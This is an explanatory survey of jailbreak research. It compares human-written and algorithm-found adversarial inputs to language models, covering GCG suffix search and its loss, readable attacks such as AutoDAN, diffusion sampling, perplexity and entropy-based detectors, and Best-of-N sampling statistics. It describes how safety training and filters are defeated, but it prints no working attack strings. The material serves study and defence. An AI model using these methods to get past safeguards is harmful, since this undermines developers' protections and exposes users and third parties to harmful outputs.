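# Adversarial inputs to language models: found by optimization or written by people

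## What counts as human-authored and what counts as optimization-found

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting how a given text continues. Developers train these models to answer questions and carry out tasks, and to refuse some requests, such as for help building a weapon. An adversarial input is one chosen because it makes a model do what its developers trained it not to do. People write many such inputs by hand, revising the wording until it works. Algorithms find others by scoring thousands of candidate texts, and the highest-scoring one is often a string that no person would think to write.

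The field of adversarial machine learning covers both human-written and optimization-found inputs. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe the field as the study of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of learned systems. A system's robustness is its ability to withstand such attacks.

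### Tokens, refusals and attacks

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For any sequence of tokens, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software around the model picks a next token, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on everything before it (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*). A refusal is one likely answer among many possible ones, and a change anywhere in the input changes these probabilities.

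Language models first learn from web text that contains plenty of objectionable material, so developers then fine-tune them to refuse requests for it. In a chatbot, the user's words are part of a longer text that also contains the developer's instructions. The user controls only part of this text, but the model reads all of it as a single sequence of tokens.

A jailbreak is an adversarial input by which the user gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. Someone plants an instruction in material the model reads, such as a web page or a calendar entry, and the instruction diverts the model from the user's task. Vassilev and colleagues classify the two separately, as direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt injection. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them by whose intent the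 attack defeats, which is the model designer's in a jailbreak and the user's in an injection. The text of a jailbreak must therefore contain a suspect request, while an injected instruction may ask for something as ordinary as sending an email, which is wrong only because the user never wanted it sent.

Attackers also differ in what they can see. An attacker with white-box access can read the model's weights and its gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output, while one with black-box access sees only outputs. Nasr and colleagues further divide black-box access by whether the service returns token probabilities along with the text or only the text.

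### What an attack success rate counts

Researchers compare attacks by attack success rate, a term that covers at least two quantities. It can be the share of attempts that work. More often it is the share of target behaviours for which at least one of K attempts works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the example of an attack that works 1% of the time. Over 90 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to about 60%, even though the attack has not improved.

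Some published comparisons set the success rate of a single attempt against that of the best of many. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a study that reported success on 89% of requests for one attack and 31% for a rival. The study counted the first attack as successful if any of 392 responses to a request succeeded, but allowed the second only one response. Any comparison of people with algorithms can have the same problem. In the human contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, only a few per cent of submissions worked against many of the targets, yet the participants together beat every challenge.

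An attack's measured success rate also depends on how success is judged. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages with little training data and gave them to three models. Under keyword matching, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, the attack succeeded on 96.0% of requests. When a language model graded the same attack for specific and convincing harmful content, the rate was 2.7%. The researchers read one model's answers and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English. Such errors may affect one kind of adversarial input more than the other. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that nonsense strings confuse models into giving off-topic or invented answers, which automated judges then mistake for compliance. If so, some published success rates for optimization-found inputs are too high.

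### Propose, score, select, update

Nasr and colleagues describe every attack on a language model, human or automated, as a loop of four steps. Something proposes candidate texts. Something scores them, usually by running them on the target. The best go through, and the attacker updates its method or its pool of candidates before the next round. Four families of attack fit the scheme:

| Attack | Propose | Score | Select | Update |
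|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided | An algorithm uses gradients to list promising token swaps | How probable the wanted answer becomes | The algorithm keeps the best swap | The edited text starts the next round |
| Reinforcement learning | An attacker model writes a candidate | A reward computed from the target's response | High-reward candidates count most | Training changes the attacker model's weights |
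| Evolutionary search | A language model rewrites earlier candidates | A judge model's rating, with comments | The algorithm keeps the top candidates | The pool of candidates changes |
| Human | A person drafts or edits a text | The person reads the result, or an automatic check reports it | The person picks what to build on | The person changes strategy |

The scoring step has to show which failed attempts came closer to succeeding. If it returns only a yes or no, the algorithm can't rank its failures, and until the first success its search is no better than guessing. Nasr and colleagues therefore had a second model rate each failed attempt from 1 to 10. But a graded score only approximates the attacker's real goal, and a search will find ways to raise the score without getting closer to that goal. In one of their experiments, where the aim was to make the target print a certain phrase,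 the attacker model found that repeating a string many times raised its score. This showed little about the defence under test, because language models' tendency to echo repetition was already well known.

People follow the same loop but use judgement instead of arithmetic. In the contest, a participant typed a text into a web form, watched the target model reason and act, and learned from an automatic check whether the attack had worked. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used, so participants then shortened the texts that had succeeded.

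A human-authored input is an adversarial input whose wording a person composed and revised by judgement, so a person both proposes and selects the wording. An optimization-found input is one that an algorithm selected by scoring many candidates against an objective, regardless of who or what proposed them. The candidates come from the search's proposal distribution, which may consist of random tokens, altered spellings or prose written by a language model. Selection pressure is how strongly the search filters these candidates, and one can measure it by the number of candidates tried or by how far the result has moved from the proposal distribution.

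*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes an early human-written attack on ChatGPT. The user claims to be a researcher studying the harms of language models and asks for help with test cases of what a model should not say. Anyone can see how the attack is meant to work, because the story gives the forbidden text a respectable purpose.

The suffix attack of Zou and colleagues is the standard example of an optimization-found input. It leaves the request unchanged and appends a suffix, a short string of tokens optimized to change the model's answer. The objective is the probability that the answer opens by agreeing to the request, since a model that starts by agreeing tends to continue. Nothing in the objective rewards a suffix for making sense. The algorithm starts from filler characters, tries single-token replacements, keeps the best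 one and repeats. According to figures cited by Nasr and colleagues, a 20-token suffix takes about 250,000 queries.

### Hard cases

Suppose a person asks a language model for ten drafts of a jailbreak, picks the third and rewrites half of it. Nasr and colleagues worked this way on a related task. They had a language model write the standing instructions for their search program, then edited them by hand. "Human-authored" is a fair label when the person has used their own judgement to recast the text. If they have only picked a draft, "model-proposed, human-selected" is more accurate. A text that a model writes in one go, with no search and no editor, is neither human-authored nor optimization-found under these definitions. This gap will matter for AI attackers, which may not need many tries.

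A search can also start from a template that a person wrote. The result is optimization-found under the definition, because an algorithm chose it, but readers learn little from that label unless they also know the selection pressure. After a handful of trials the text is still the template with a few words changed, while after a hundred thousand little of the template may remain. The persuasion attack in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison applies little selection pressure. A language model rewrites the request using each of five persuasion techniques, and an automatic scorer chooses among the five results, all of which are ordinary persuasive prose.

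A published suffix that was found by optimization is easy to classify when a person pastes it into a chat window. It is still optimization-found, because the person neither proposed nor selected anything. If the search ran on some other model, the suffix's success is a case of attack transfer. Pasted suffixes can still spoil a dataset, because they will be labeled "human" in a log of what people typed. Nasr and colleagues also suspect that some entrants in open contests use scripts to flood the submission form. The inputs collected from a human contest are therefore mostly, but perhaps not wholly, human-authored.

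### Authorship, readability and strength

Whether an adversarial input was written by a person or found by optimization does not determine how readable or how strong it is. Some human-written inputs are unreadable, some optimization-found inputs are readable, and neither kind is always stronger.

The searches that Nasr and colleagues ran with a language model as proposer produced text that would pass for ordinary office writing. One successful input reads like a short note about a company rule on rescheduled meetings. Even a search over raw tokens can produce text closer to prose if its replacements are restricted. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, so ordinary prose scores low and random tokens score high. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes a token search limited to replacements that passed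 a perplexity filter built on counts of neighbouring words. The word pairs in its output shifted towards those common in ordinary text, but this likeness is statistical, and a reader might still find the result odd. People can also write unreadable inputs, for example by encoding a request in Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits.

An attack's success rate varies with the target model at least as much as with whether a person or an optimizer wrote the attack. Nguyen and colleagues tested a fixed science-fiction template and the suffix attack on the same 50 requests, with one final response per request and the same model as judge. The template succeeded on 30% of requests with Llama 2, 32% with Vicuna and 50% with Qwen3, and the suffixes succeeded on 18%, 34% and 28%, respectively. With only 50 requests, some of those gaps could be noise, and the researchers claim no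 statistical significance. Zou and colleagues found a much wider spread using suffixes alone. Suffixes found on small open models worked on up to 84% of requests put to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on 2.1% of those put to Claude.

### From image classifiers to language models

The expectation that algorithms find the best attacks comes from computer vision. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that pixel changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier give the wrong label, as the survey *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (2023) recounts. Later demonstrations made stop signs register as speed limit signs. Pixel values vary smoothly, so an algorithm can follow the gradient in small steps, and simple programs of this type, which needed little computation, broke defences far more reliably than any person could. Nasr and colleagues point out that this was unusual, because in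 the rest of computer security people find most new attacks with software assisting them.

Researchers tried the same approach on language models, but with little success. Text is made of discrete tokens, so a word can't be changed slightly the way a shade of grey can. Carlini and colleagues could not find reliable attacks by automatic search over text, but on models that also accept pictures, they could optimize an image until the model produced toxic text. This suggests that the models were fragile all along and that the text search had failed to expose it. The suffix attack of July 2023 improved automated search over text, but in October 2025 Nasr and colleagues still described automated attacks as slow, resource-intensive and routinely outdone by experts.

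Progress also became harder to judge, because identifying a harmful answer requires a definition of harm and a judge, while a mislabelled photograph is plainly wrong. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues that the field's problems have become less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) predicted that expense would stop outsiders from breaking one defence after another, as they had broken more than 50 in the earlier literature. Nasr and colleagues bypassed 12 defences within the year. However, several of them work at the largest AI companies, and they assumed an attacker with ample computing power, so the prediction may still hold for everyone else.

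Many developers test with static attacks, which reuse a fixed set of known inputs, rather than adaptive attacks, which adjust to the defence they face. Expert-written inputs suit static tests because testers can collect them now by holding a contest, whereas they cannot collect inputs from an AI system that does not yet exist. A good result against experts is evidence of robustness against such a system only if its inputs would resemble what experts write, or if there is robustness transfer, meaning that resistance to one family of inputs extends to another.

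## Why gradient-guided search produces unreadable text

Whether adversarial inputs produced by more capable AI systems will resemble expert writing depends partly on why today's searches return gibberish. If gibberish is what works best on a language model, any strong attacker should produce it. But if it results from how one kind of algorithm searches, an attacker that searches differently may never produce any. This section examines Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the algorithm behind the suffix attack by Zou and colleagues. Researchers have modified GCG many times since 2023, and AI agents have designed their own variants, but it remains a common baseline for new attacks.

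### The loss and the search loop

A search needs a number that falls as the attack gets closer to working. To get one, Zou and colleagues fix a target, which is a short opening that agrees to the request and restates it, and measure how improbable this opening is. For a request r, a suffix x and a target made up of the tokens t₁ to tₘ, the loss is

L(x) = −[log p(t₁ | r, x) + log p(t₂ | r, x, t₁) + … + log p(tₘ | r, x, t₁, …, tₘ₋₁)]

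Each term is the logarithm of one target token's probability, given the request, the suffix and the target tokens before it. A token with a probability of 0.1% adds 6.9 to the loss, and one at 90% adds 0.1. The loss approaches zero as the model becomes certain to open its answer with the target.

The length of the target is a compromise. A target containing the whole forbidden answer would restrict the search to one of many usable wordings, and the suffix would work for only one request. With only the word "Sure" as the target, the search might find a suffix that tells the model to forget the request and tell a joke, which would make "Sure" a likely opening but gain the attacker nothing. An opening that restates the request avoids both problems. To find one suffix for many requests, Zou and colleagues add up the losses for 25 requests, and to find one that works on several models, they add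 up the losses across models as well.

To lower the loss, the search has to choose which token to change and what to replace it with. A 20-token suffix and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allow 640,000 possible single swaps. Running the model on every one would take far too long, so GCG uses the gradient to estimate all their effects at once. Each token is represented as a list of 32,000 numbers, all zero except for a one at the token's place in the vocabulary. Only lists of this form correspond to real text, but the loss is a smooth function of the numbers, so it has a slope with respect to each of them. The predicted change in the loss from replacing token a with token b is the slope for b minus the slope for a.

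The prediction is rough because the slope is accurate only for tiny changes, and swapping a whole token is a much larger one. GCG therefore uses the prediction only to shortlist promising tokens for each position. It picks swaps at random from these shortlists, runs the model on each resulting suffix, and starts the next round from the one with the lowest actual loss. A standard run has 500 rounds of 512 candidates each, or 256,000 in total.

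Small changes to this loop greatly affect how often it succeeds. AutoPrompt, an older method, chooses one position in advance for each round and tests swaps only there. When the goal was to make the open model Vicuna output an exact harmful string, AutoPrompt succeeded on 25% of the strings and GCG on 88%. Two other methods, which optimize continuous stand-ins for tokens and convert them back into text, succeeded on none.

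L(x) also shows why the search does not favor readable text. The suffix appears only after the vertical bar, as a condition on the target's probability, so the formula does not measure how probable the suffix itself is as text. An English sentence and a jumble of code fragments rank equally if they make the target equally likely.

### How many strings are prose?

A search that ignores readability produces almost only gibberish, though in principle it could also produce prose. A first explanation is that there are far more gibberish strings than readable ones.

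A 20-token suffix over a vocabulary of 32,000 can take 32,000²⁰ forms, or about 10⁹⁰. We can use perplexity to estimate how many of these are ordinary prose. A text with a perplexity of 30 is as hard to predict, token by token, as a fair draw from 30 options. If ordinary prose has that perplexity, there are about 30²⁰, or 10^29.5, ordinary 20-token passages. Roughly one string in 10⁶⁰ is then prose, so we would expect about 10⁻⁵⁵ prose passages among 256,000 random strings.

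The figure of 30 is an assumption, but the conclusion hardly depends on it. *AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a median perplexity of 126 for more than 20,000 prompts from real users. If we use 126 instead of 30, one string in 10⁴⁸ counts as prose. Only a tenth of the user prompts had a perplexity above 884, and even with that as the limit, only one string in 10³¹ counts as prose.

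However, this argument counts all strings, while an attacker cares only about the ones that work, and the count doesn't show how many of those are prose. Suppose that one prose suffix in a thousand works, and one random string in 10⁷⁰. Almost all working suffixes would then be prose, even though prose makes up a tiny share of all suffixes. Most working suffixes are unreadable unless prose works at least 10⁶⁰ times as often as random tokens do. The ratio could be that large, because random tokens may work too rarely for any amount of sampling to measure the rate. GCG's success doesn't show how often random strings work, because each of its 256,000 candidates is a one-token variation on the suffix kept from the previous round, not a random draw.

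There is good evidence that some kinds of prose often work as adversarial inputs. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) describes an attack that replaces the search with sampling. A diffusion language model can fill in blanks in a text in any order, whereas an ordinary one writes from left to right. The attacker can therefore fix the wanted answer and have the diffusion model fill in a prompt that might have come before it. A modest number of samples is enough for at least one success, unless very few of these prompts work on the target.

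The prompts had low perplexity, and the diffusion model needed no access to the model under attack. On three ordinary open models, every request had at least one sampled prompt that succeeded. On three versions of Llama 3 that developers had trained specifically to resist attacks, the success rates were 98%, 100% and 88%. The fixed answer steers the diffusion model towards text that would plausibly lead to it, so these prompts are not a random sample of prose. Still, readable text contains many working attacks, and they are common enough among prompts of this kind for an attacker to find them by sampling.

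So the count can't show that readable attacks are scarce. It can explain why a search that ignores readability doesn't find them, but a count of what happens at each step of the search is more convincing. Suppose the current suffix is decent prose and the algorithm swaps one token. At a perplexity of 30, about 30 of the 32,000 tokens would fit the words before the gap, and fewer would also fit the words after it. If the algorithm chose 512 candidates without regard to fit, the expected number of fluent ones would be at most about 0.5. The text would stay readable only if, in every round, a fluent candidate appeared and had a lower loss than all the others. In practice, GCG usually starts from a row of filler characters, so there is no prose to preserve.

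Gradient-guided search doesn't reward readability, but it can still pick up scraps of instruction because meaning sometimes helps to lower the loss. The resulting text therefore varies in how unreadable it is. Zou and colleagues found a suffix containing a near-English instruction to repeat the first sentence and include the word "Sure", which is close to a statement of the search's objective. They noticed more structure of this kind when they optimized one suffix for several requests and models, although this was an impression and they did not count cases. Another typical suffix consisted of real words about grammar and punctuation that made no sense together.

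### Adding the missing term

If the text is unreadable because the loss ignores the suffix's own probability, the obvious remedy is to include it. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) argue for this on statistical grounds in *BayesPrompt*. Finding a prompt for a given answer is an inverse problem, and a huge number of strings can make the same answer likely. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a prompt given an answer is proportional to the probability of the answer given the prompt, multiplied by the probability of the prompt. GCG uses only the first factor. With both factors, the loss becomes −log P(answer | prompt) − log P(prompt), and the second term penalizes gibberish.

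One experiment used 371 harmless trivia questions and a small Llama model with one billion parameters. Given only an answer, such as the name of a racing driver, each method had to find a prompt that would produce it. Plain GCG often found strings that made the answer much more probable than the original human-written question did. These strings were mostly fragments of code mixed with words from several languages.

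The second term alone did little for readability. When GCG started from random tokens, the prompts it found with the extended loss were still far less fluent than human questions. The prompts became much more fluent when the same search, with the same loss, started from a draft question written by a second model, which the researchers had trained to generate questions from answers. Their fluency scores then overlapped substantially with those of the human questions, though they made the answer somewhat less likely than the human questions did.

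Nando Tezoh and colleagues attribute unreadable prompts to the missing term, but their results suggest that the path the search takes matters as much. A greedy search that changes one token at a time can't easily get from noise to a sentence, because most intermediate changes improve neither fluency nor the answer's probability. Their method avoids this problem by starting from a fluent draft and using a language model to propose each edit. The algorithm then accepts or rejects the edit at random, with odds that depend on the combined probability. This produced the most fluent prompts of all the methods compared, though the answer was slightly less probable. The experiment covered one small model and no refusals, so it is better evidence about how search produces gibberish than about jailbreaks.

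### Searches that have to stay readable

Readable text helps attackers because defenders can filter out gibberish automatically. In October 2023, two groups published attacks designed to produce readable prompts, and both named their attack AutoDAN, after "Do Anything Now", a well-known human-written jailbreak.

The AutoDAN of Zhu and colleagues keeps the gradient but writes the suffix from left to right, one token at a time. It scores each possible next token v by a weighted sum:

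w · log p(target | request, suffix so far, v) + log p(v | request, suffix so far)

The first term is GCG's objective with the sign reversed, the second measures how naturally v continues the text, and w sets the balance. As in GCG, the search uses the gradient to shortlist tokens, then runs the model to rank them by their exact scores. But Zhu and colleagues had to use the fluency term for the shortlist too, because the gradient alone often selected no readable tokens.

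The influence of each term in the sum depends on the preceding text. After "by", many continuations are about equally natural, so the attack term determines which one is chosen. After "by inject", almost nothing fits except "ing", so the fluency term outweighs the attack term. The attack therefore shapes the text mostly where a writer would have a free choice of words. The search also works from left to right, so it never changes an early word in a finished sentence, a change that could spoil everything after it.

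The table shows the results on Vicuna with 7 billion parameters. Each suffix came from a search over 25 requests. The success rate is the share of 25 other requests on which the suffix worked, averaged over five searches. The filter rejects any suffix with a perplexity above 884.

| Method | Perplexity of the suffix | Success without a filter | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 287,884 | 96.4% | 0% |
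| GCG with a fluency term | 1,143 | 86.9% | 21.1% |
| AutoDAN | 12 | 88.0% | 88.0% |

Requiring readable text lowered the attacker's success rate by about eight percentage points on this model. As in the trivia experiment, the middle row shows that adding a fluency term to an otherwise unchanged GCG greatly reduces perplexity but leaves most of the suffixes well outside the range of normal text.

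Readable suffixes also transferred better to other models when the search had used only Vicuna. AutoDAN's suffixes jailbroke GPT-3.5 on 66.1% of requests and GPT-4 on 29.4%, compared with 16.7% and 0% for GCG's. Part of GCG's success on Vicuna seems to come from quirks of that model.

All of these rates are probably somewhat too high. Zhu and colleagues judged success by keyword matching, which overestimated success by 9% to 15%, depending on the model, when they checked it against 600 responses labelled by hand. The open models in the test were also easy targets, and one of them, Pythia, complied with 84% of the requests without any suffix. On Llama 2, which refuses far more reliably, Zhu and colleagues concede that achieving both high success and readability remained a challenge for their method.

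### Did the search rediscover human strategies?

Zhu and colleagues report that AutoDAN found jailbreak strategies that people commonly use, although it was given no examples of jailbreaks.

The evidence is a set of example suffixes sorted into two groups. Three of the five examples shown move the request into an unusual setting: a fictional city of the future, an answer written only in Korean, and a piece of Python code. The other two add detailed instructions about the form of the answer, such as using an earlier text as a template. Earlier researchers had described both strategies in human-written jailbreaks and explained why they work. Safety training may not cover unusual settings, and a model trained to follow detailed instructions may follow them instead of refusing.

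The resemblance is real, although some of the suffixes drift off topic within a sentence or two. Five chosen examples can't show how often the method produces such strategies. A language model might also produce some of them without any attack objective, because a fictional setting or a demand for a particular format is a natural way to extend a request. Comparing the suffixes with fluent continuations written without that objective would help test this.

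AutoDAN's prompts should also somewhat resemble human jailbreaks, because its fluency term is Vicuna's prediction of the next word, and Vicuna learned to predict words mostly from human writing. A search confined to words that a person might plausibly write next should tend to find strategies that people have found. Zhu and colleagues say that the prompts come "from scratch", which is accurate in the sense that nobody gave the method a jailbreak to copy, but human writing still influenced which words it proposed. The examples therefore fit the idea that readable search and human experts exploit the same weaknesses, but they don't show that a search would reach human strategies without human text to guide it.

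The other AutoDAN, by Liu and colleagues, relies more directly on human writing. It is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a pool of candidate prompts, recombines parts of the best ones and makes small changes. Zhu and colleagues point out that it needs existing human-written jailbreaks to fill the first pool, and that its output can't move far from them. It still achieved high success on Llama 2 with readable text, but its results vary widely by model. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* reports that it succeeded on 97% of requests with Qwen 2.5 and 12% with Phi 4 Mini.

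Two later methods, AdvPrompter and BEAST, get their fluency from language models instead. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) summarizes both. AdvPrompter trains a small language model to write suffixes that make the target model misbehave. The optimization happens during training, so the small model can then write new suffixes quickly. BEAST uses beam search, which extends several partial texts in parallel and drops the less promising ones at each step.

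Methods that produce readable attacks use something other than the attack objective to choose which candidates to try. Liu's AutoDAN uses a pool of human jailbreaks, while Zhu's AutoDAN and AdvPrompter use a language model. Readability therefore depends mostly on how a method proposes candidates. GCG's output looks inhuman because it proposes raw tokens, but a method can propose more readable candidates and still use optimization.

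### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter rejects any text whose perplexity is above some threshold. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log p(token | earlier tokens) over the text's tokens. A windowed filter applies the same calculation to short stretches of the text, because averaging over a long ordinary request can mask a short burst of noise.

Such filters work well against plain GCG, as the table shows, because its suffixes are thousands of times more surprising than normal prompts. But at the threshold of 884, Zhu and colleagues' filter also wrongly flagged 10% of real users' prompts, which may contain code, lists or unusual languages. A developer would probably send flagged prompts for a second check rather than simply block them.

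Readable suffixes get past perplexity filters. To push AutoDAN's success rate below 60%, a filter would have to flag more than 90% of ordinary prompts. Zhu and colleagues conclude that no perplexity filter can defend effectively against their method. But their figures imply that most of the suffixes are more predictable than 90% of ordinary prompts, so a filter that also rejected unusually predictable text would catch many of them. An attacker who knew about this filter could presumably generate suffixes of normal predictability.

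### A detector for fluent suffixes

Alshaalan and Rodrigues looked for a trace that optimization leaves even in fluent text. Their detector uses entropy, which is zero when the model is certain of the next token and high when many tokens are plausible. They suggest that high entropy helps an attacker who must stay fluent, because it leaves more tokens to choose from. AutoDAN uses this same freedom after a word like "by". A fluent suffix might therefore have slightly raised entropy over its whole length, even if no single word stands out.

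The detector treats the message as a series of measurements and looks for the point at which the series changes. It takes its baseline from the developer's fixed instructions at the start of the conversation. For each token of the user's message it computes Zₜ, the deviation of the entropy from this baseline, in units of the typical spread. It then keeps a running total that can't fall below zero:

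Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ)

In ordinary text, the positive and negative deviations roughly cancel and the total keeps returning to zero. If the entropy stays high, the total climbs until it crosses a threshold and sets off the alarm. The last point where the total was zero is an estimate of where the suffix begins.

The test set contained 1,012 attacks from five families: GCG, both methods named AutoDAN, AdvPrompter and BEAST. Alshaalan and Rodrigues compared these with 1,012 harmless prompts chosen to match the fluent attacks in perplexity, so a filter on overall perplexity could do no better than chance.

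On LLaMA-2-7B, the changepoint detector reached an AUROC of 0.88, meaning that it gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt 88% of the time. The best windowed filter reached 0.77, and overall perplexity reached 0.46. On Vicuna-7B, however, a filter based only on the single most surprising token did better than the detector, at 0.85 against 0.82.

On LLaMA-2-7B, about 80% of the detector's alarms fell inside an adversarial suffix and the rest on harmless prompts. None fell in the malicious request that came before a suffix, so the detector was responding to the suffixes and not to the harmful topic. Entropy does not seem to be essential, because the AUROC rose to 0.92 when Alshaalan and Rodrigues accumulated each token's surprise in the same way instead. Most of the gain comes from adding up small deviations over many tokens, which an overall average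 hides.

Text can therefore be readable and still differ measurably from ordinary prompts. It is less clear how specific this difference is to optimization, because the set contained no human-written jailbreaks and the harmless prompts had nothing appended to them. A prompt in which a user types a question and then pastes in a page of notes might show the same difference.

The detector also generalized poorly to new attacks, at least with a fixed threshold. Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the threshold with one family of attacks left out, then tested on that family. They measured the results by F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The detector averaged between 0.45 and 0.49 and the best windowed filter between 0.47 and 0.51, so the detector no longer had a lead. Both scores are low partly because each test set a single family against all 1,012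 harmless prompts. None of the attacks targeted the detector's running total, though some of the GCG suffixes had been through a search that aimed to evade a separate safety classifier. An adaptive attacker could add a penalty for the running total to the loss.

### Token search on newer models

GCG needs white-box access, so to attack a closed commercial model, the attacker has to run the search on an open model and hope the resulting suffix transfers. Searching longer does not always improve transfer. In one long run by Zou and colleagues, success on other models rose during the first half and then began to fall, probably because the suffix was overfitting to the models that supplied the gradients.

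In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) used plain GCG to optimize suffixes on Llama 2 with 20 requests, then tested them on 200 standard ones. The suffixes worked on 43.7% of requests with Llama 2 and 44.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model from 2025, but on only 5.8% with Gemma 7B, an older Google model. Newer models are therefore not always harder targets for this method, at least among small ones.

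Xiao and colleagues also show that token search can do better than plain GCG. The suffix with the lowest loss at one step often leads to a dead end, and a single greedy run cannot backtrack. They ran several short searches, continued only the most promising ones, and judged suffixes partly by the requests on which the attack had not yet succeeded. This raised the success rate to 78.7% on Llama 2 and 56.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in less computing time. A model that resists GCG may therefore be less robust than it appears, because the search may have been too weak.

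Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, see the fixed target as the main weakness. A well-trained model is very unlikely to begin with an opening such as "Sure, here is", and may still refuse after producing it. In each round, their method samples answers from the model, picks one that is harmful and relevant to the request, and optimizes the suffix towards it. Changing the suffix changes which answers the model is likely to give, so the method then chooses a new target. It reportedly succeeded on all 100 requests with each of 40 open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters. The strongest earlier gradient methods averaged 53.2% on the four models used for comparison.

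The perfect score calls for caution for two reasons. First, the automatic scorer used to judge success measures much the same qualities as the one used to pick the targets, such as harmfulness and relevance. The search may therefore have produced answers that score well but that a human judge would not accept. Second, the default version adjusts all the positions of the suffix jointly instead of swapping one token at a time, as GCG does. The result is therefore evidence about gradient-guided attacks in general and only indirectly about GCG.

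Training can make a much larger difference than a model's age. In *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, GCG succeeded on 97% of requests with Phi 4 Mini, 96% with Qwen 2.5 and 70% with the standard Llama 3, but on only 20%, 8% and 1% with three versions of Llama 3 specially trained against attacks. Fluent sampled prompts succeeded 88% to 100% of the time on those same three versions, so a low score for GCG is poor evidence that a model is safe from readable attacks. None of these comparisons covers the leading commercial models of 2026. The newest closed model tested is Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which was never a flagship, and how well transferred suffixes work on current flagships is still an open question.

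## Best-of-N sampling and how far selection moves a text from its source

Best-of-N jailbreaking makes random surface changes to a plain harmful request and sends the result to the model. If the model refuses, the attack starts again from the original wording, whereas gradient search builds each candidate from the best one so far. This crude method is useful for understanding selection in general because its attempts are independent, so simple probability theory limits how far choosing among them can move a text from its source.

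### Random changes, repeated

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, December 2024) introduced the attack. A program shuffled letters within words, changed the case of letters, and put in occasional wrong characters, while keeping the request intelligible. A language model graded each answer, and the program stopped at the first harmful one or after N attempts. The test used 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The researchers read every flagged answer themselves to remove grading errors, and counted an answer as harmful if it gave relevant information, even incomplete information.

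With N at 10,000, at least one attempt succeeded on 89% of requests with GPT-4o, 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. A single unaltered request succeeded 0.6% of the time with Claude and never with Gemini. With Claude, 100 attempts were enough for 41% of requests. These models are from 2024, so the figures are not estimates for current models.

A model samples its answer at random, so even an unaltered request might succeed if the attacker keeps sending it. Changing the request also changes the probabilities of the possible answers. To separate these effects, Hughes and colleagues sent the unaltered requests 500 times each. With random changes, the success rate was 3.5 to 22 times as high, depending on the model. They also ran the full attack at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable next token. That lowered the success rates against the text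 models by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points. Most of the attack's success therefore comes from varying the input.

The type of variation seems to matter less. The attack also worked with pictures of the request in random fonts and colours, and with recordings of it at random speeds and pitches.

### How rare successes add up

Even an attack that works on only 0.1% of attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000.

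The same arithmetic applies to grading errors. A judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of safe answers would give a perfectly safe model a 63% attack success rate over 1,000 attempts. Real judges can make much larger errors. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) hand-labelled 500 answers from a Best-of-N run on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, and estimated that only 14% of the answers flagged by one automatic judge were harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge. The hand check by Hughes and colleagues therefore makes their success rates more credible than automatic grading alone would.

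Requests also differ in difficulty. If a request succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the expected success rate over a set of requests is

ASR(N) = 1 − E[(1 − p)ᴺ]

where E is the average over requests. Suppose that half the requests have a p of 1% and the other half 0.01%. The success rate is 32% after 100 attempts, 55% after 1,000 and 82% after 10,000. If every request instead had the average p of about 0.5%, the rate after 1,000 attempts would already be above 99%. The real curve rises slowly because the easy requests fall early, and further progress depends on the hard ones.

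### The dispute over the power law

Hughes and colleagues found that their curves roughly followed a power law:

−ln(ASR) = a·N⁻ᵇ

When the success rate is high, the left side is close to the share of requests that still haven't succeeded. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in attempts shrinks the left side by the same factor. The researchers fitted the law to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict success rates for text after 10,000 attempts. The predictions were off by 4.4 percentage points on average, and were consistently too low where the final rate was high.

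The share of requests that resist all N attempts can follow a power law even though each request's own chance of resisting falls exponentially. If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across requests, the average of (1 − p)ᴺ is exactly 1/(N + 1), which is a power law for large N. This happens because a few requests always have p close enough to zero to resist more attempts. If every request has a p of at least 1%, the share that resists can't exceed 0.99ᴺ, which shrinks exponentially.

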